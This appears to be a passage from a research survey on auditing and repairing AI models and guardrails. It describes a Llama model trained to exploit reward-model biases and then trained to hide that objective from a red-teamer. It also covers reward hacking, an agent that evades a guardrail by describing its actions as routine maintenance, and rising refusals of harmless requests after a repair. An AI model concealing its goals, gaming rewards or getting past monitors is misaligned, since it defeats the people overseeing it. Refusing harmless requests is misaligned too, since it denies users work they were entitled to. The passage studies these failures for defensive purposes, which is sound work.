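In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, for example by recommending movies and writing numbers with needless decimal places. They then trained it to hide this objective. At each stage, an automated red-teamer based on Claude tried to get the model to reveal what it was doing in 100 conversations.

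The red-teamer obtained confessions before the concealment training but almost none afterwards, even when it already knew which biases the model exploited. The model still exploited them as before, which the team could measure directly from its ordinary answers to 100 prompts for each of ten biases, chosen so that the bias would apply. The red-teamer's search found little because it looked for admissions rather than for signs of the biases in those answers.

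The concealment training used conversations from the same red-teamer, so this is a harder case than a model that nobody has trained to evade a search. Still, two other questioning methods that the training did not use also failed afterwards. Similarly, if developers retrain a guardrail on the findings of one search and then run that search again, an empty result may only show that the guardrail has learned to handle that search's scenarios.

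Planted faults make an empty result more informative. If a search finds each fault independently with probability $c$, it misses all of $k$ faults with probability $(1-c)^k$. At a recovery rate of 60%, the search would miss all of three real faults only 6% of the time. At 20%, it would miss them all 51% of the time, so an empty result would be weak evidence that the target is sound.

### Correction as a test of the diagnosis

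Repairing the model can also test a diagnosis. For example, the guardrail predicted that a grandmother would spend her birthday alone but didn't count this as harm. If its definition of harm is too narrow, training it on examples of loneliness as harm should also change its verdict when everyone forgets to invite a colleague to a farewell party. Better data about family visits should make no difference. If only the birthday verdicts improve, the model has probably learned the examples instead of the broader definition.

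Most published corrections of this kind concern reward models. Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, retrain a reward model on adversarial examples. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to guide a generator toward answers it misjudges, while trying not to change whether people would prefer or reject each answer. They report that retraining on a small set of these failures improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average without making the model worse on ordinary data.

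RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, corrects patterns instead of single failures. For each pair of answers that people have ranked, it leaves the better answer unchanged and adds to the worse one a feature that the reward model is suspected of wrongly favoring. It then trains the model to keep preferring the better answer. The paper reports less exploitation of the reward model's flaws and largely unchanged performance on general evaluation. Testers could do the same with a guardrail. Once raters have confirmed that an official's approval doesn't change how harmful the scenarios are, the approval could be added to harmful scenarios and the guardrail trained to keep its harm rating high.

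*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repairs a small chatbot and the reward model that trains it. A language model writes attacks by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. The team repairs the reward model first, because a faulty one would keep rewarding the chatbot for the same failures. In the first round, 63.5% of the attempts exposed a failure. In a second round, after the repair, 4.3% did.

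Because the second round used the same method as the first, part of this drop may be specific to that kind of attack. But the chatbot also improved on separate safety tests, including HarmBench, where its share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95%. This is better evidence of a general fix than Redwood had for its injury classifier, which became harder to attack but no more reliable on ordinary text.

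The repair also raised the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused from 7% to 10%, or to 19% when the team left out training examples meant to prevent such refusals. Many of the remaining failures were ambiguous, and Liang and colleagues argue that removing them would mean refusing many more harmless requests. In a search for false clearances, raters might disagree about many such cases, and training a guardrail to block them all would create false alarms.

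### When one fix creates another bias

A correction can also remove one bias and strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot with a reward model and subtracted points for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty probably had this effect because the reward model also favors a confident tone, which let the chatbot gain points by sounding sure when longer answers no longer raised its score.

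Tests on a fixed set of answers don't reveal such a shift, because the chatbot starts to write answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend testing the answers a chatbot writes after training on the corrected reward, and measuring features besides the one the correction was meant to change.

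A guardrail faces similar pressure when the agent it monitors learns which actions get through. If developers stop the guardrail from trusting an official's approval, the agent might learn to describe its actions as routine maintenance instead. A test that contains only approved actions would still show complete success. The developers would have to let the agent adapt to the repaired guardrail, or run a new search against it, and then have people rate the actions that now pass. They would also need to check whether the guardrail now blocks ordinary approved actions that are harmless.

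### Retraining and the Scientist AI's data

Retraining on search results raises a particular problem for the Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues require that its training observations not be "adversarially curated". Confirmed cases come from a search that selects scenarios because the model gets them wrong, so adding them to the training data could break one of the conditions on which the argument for honest predictions depends. This is an inference from the requirement, not a result in the paper.

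Suppose 10% of officially approved actions are harmful, and developers give a Predictor 500 confirmed false clearances, all involving official approval. All 500 actions are harmful because the search kept only harmful cases. A Predictor that treats them as a fair sample would learn that approval is a sign of danger and might start to block harmless actions.

Developers could instead use the search only to choose a subject. They would then collect approved actions on that subject at random, whether harmful or harmless, so that about 50 of the 500 new cases were harmful. This overrepresents approved actions compared with real use, but it doesn't distort the share of them that cause harm. Developers could also record how each case was selected. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows that only harmful cases could be selected would not conclude from them that most approved actions are harmful. It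 is not known whether a trained Predictor would also account for the selection.

If the disagreement is only about what counts as harm, developers can rewrite the description of $H$ instead of retraining. Correcting a bad forecast requires new evidence, and human ratings can enter the Scientist AI's data only as claims, such as "18 of 20 raters called this action harmful". These claims would change the Predictor's estimate of the harm only as far as it treats the raters' opinion as evidence of what will happen.
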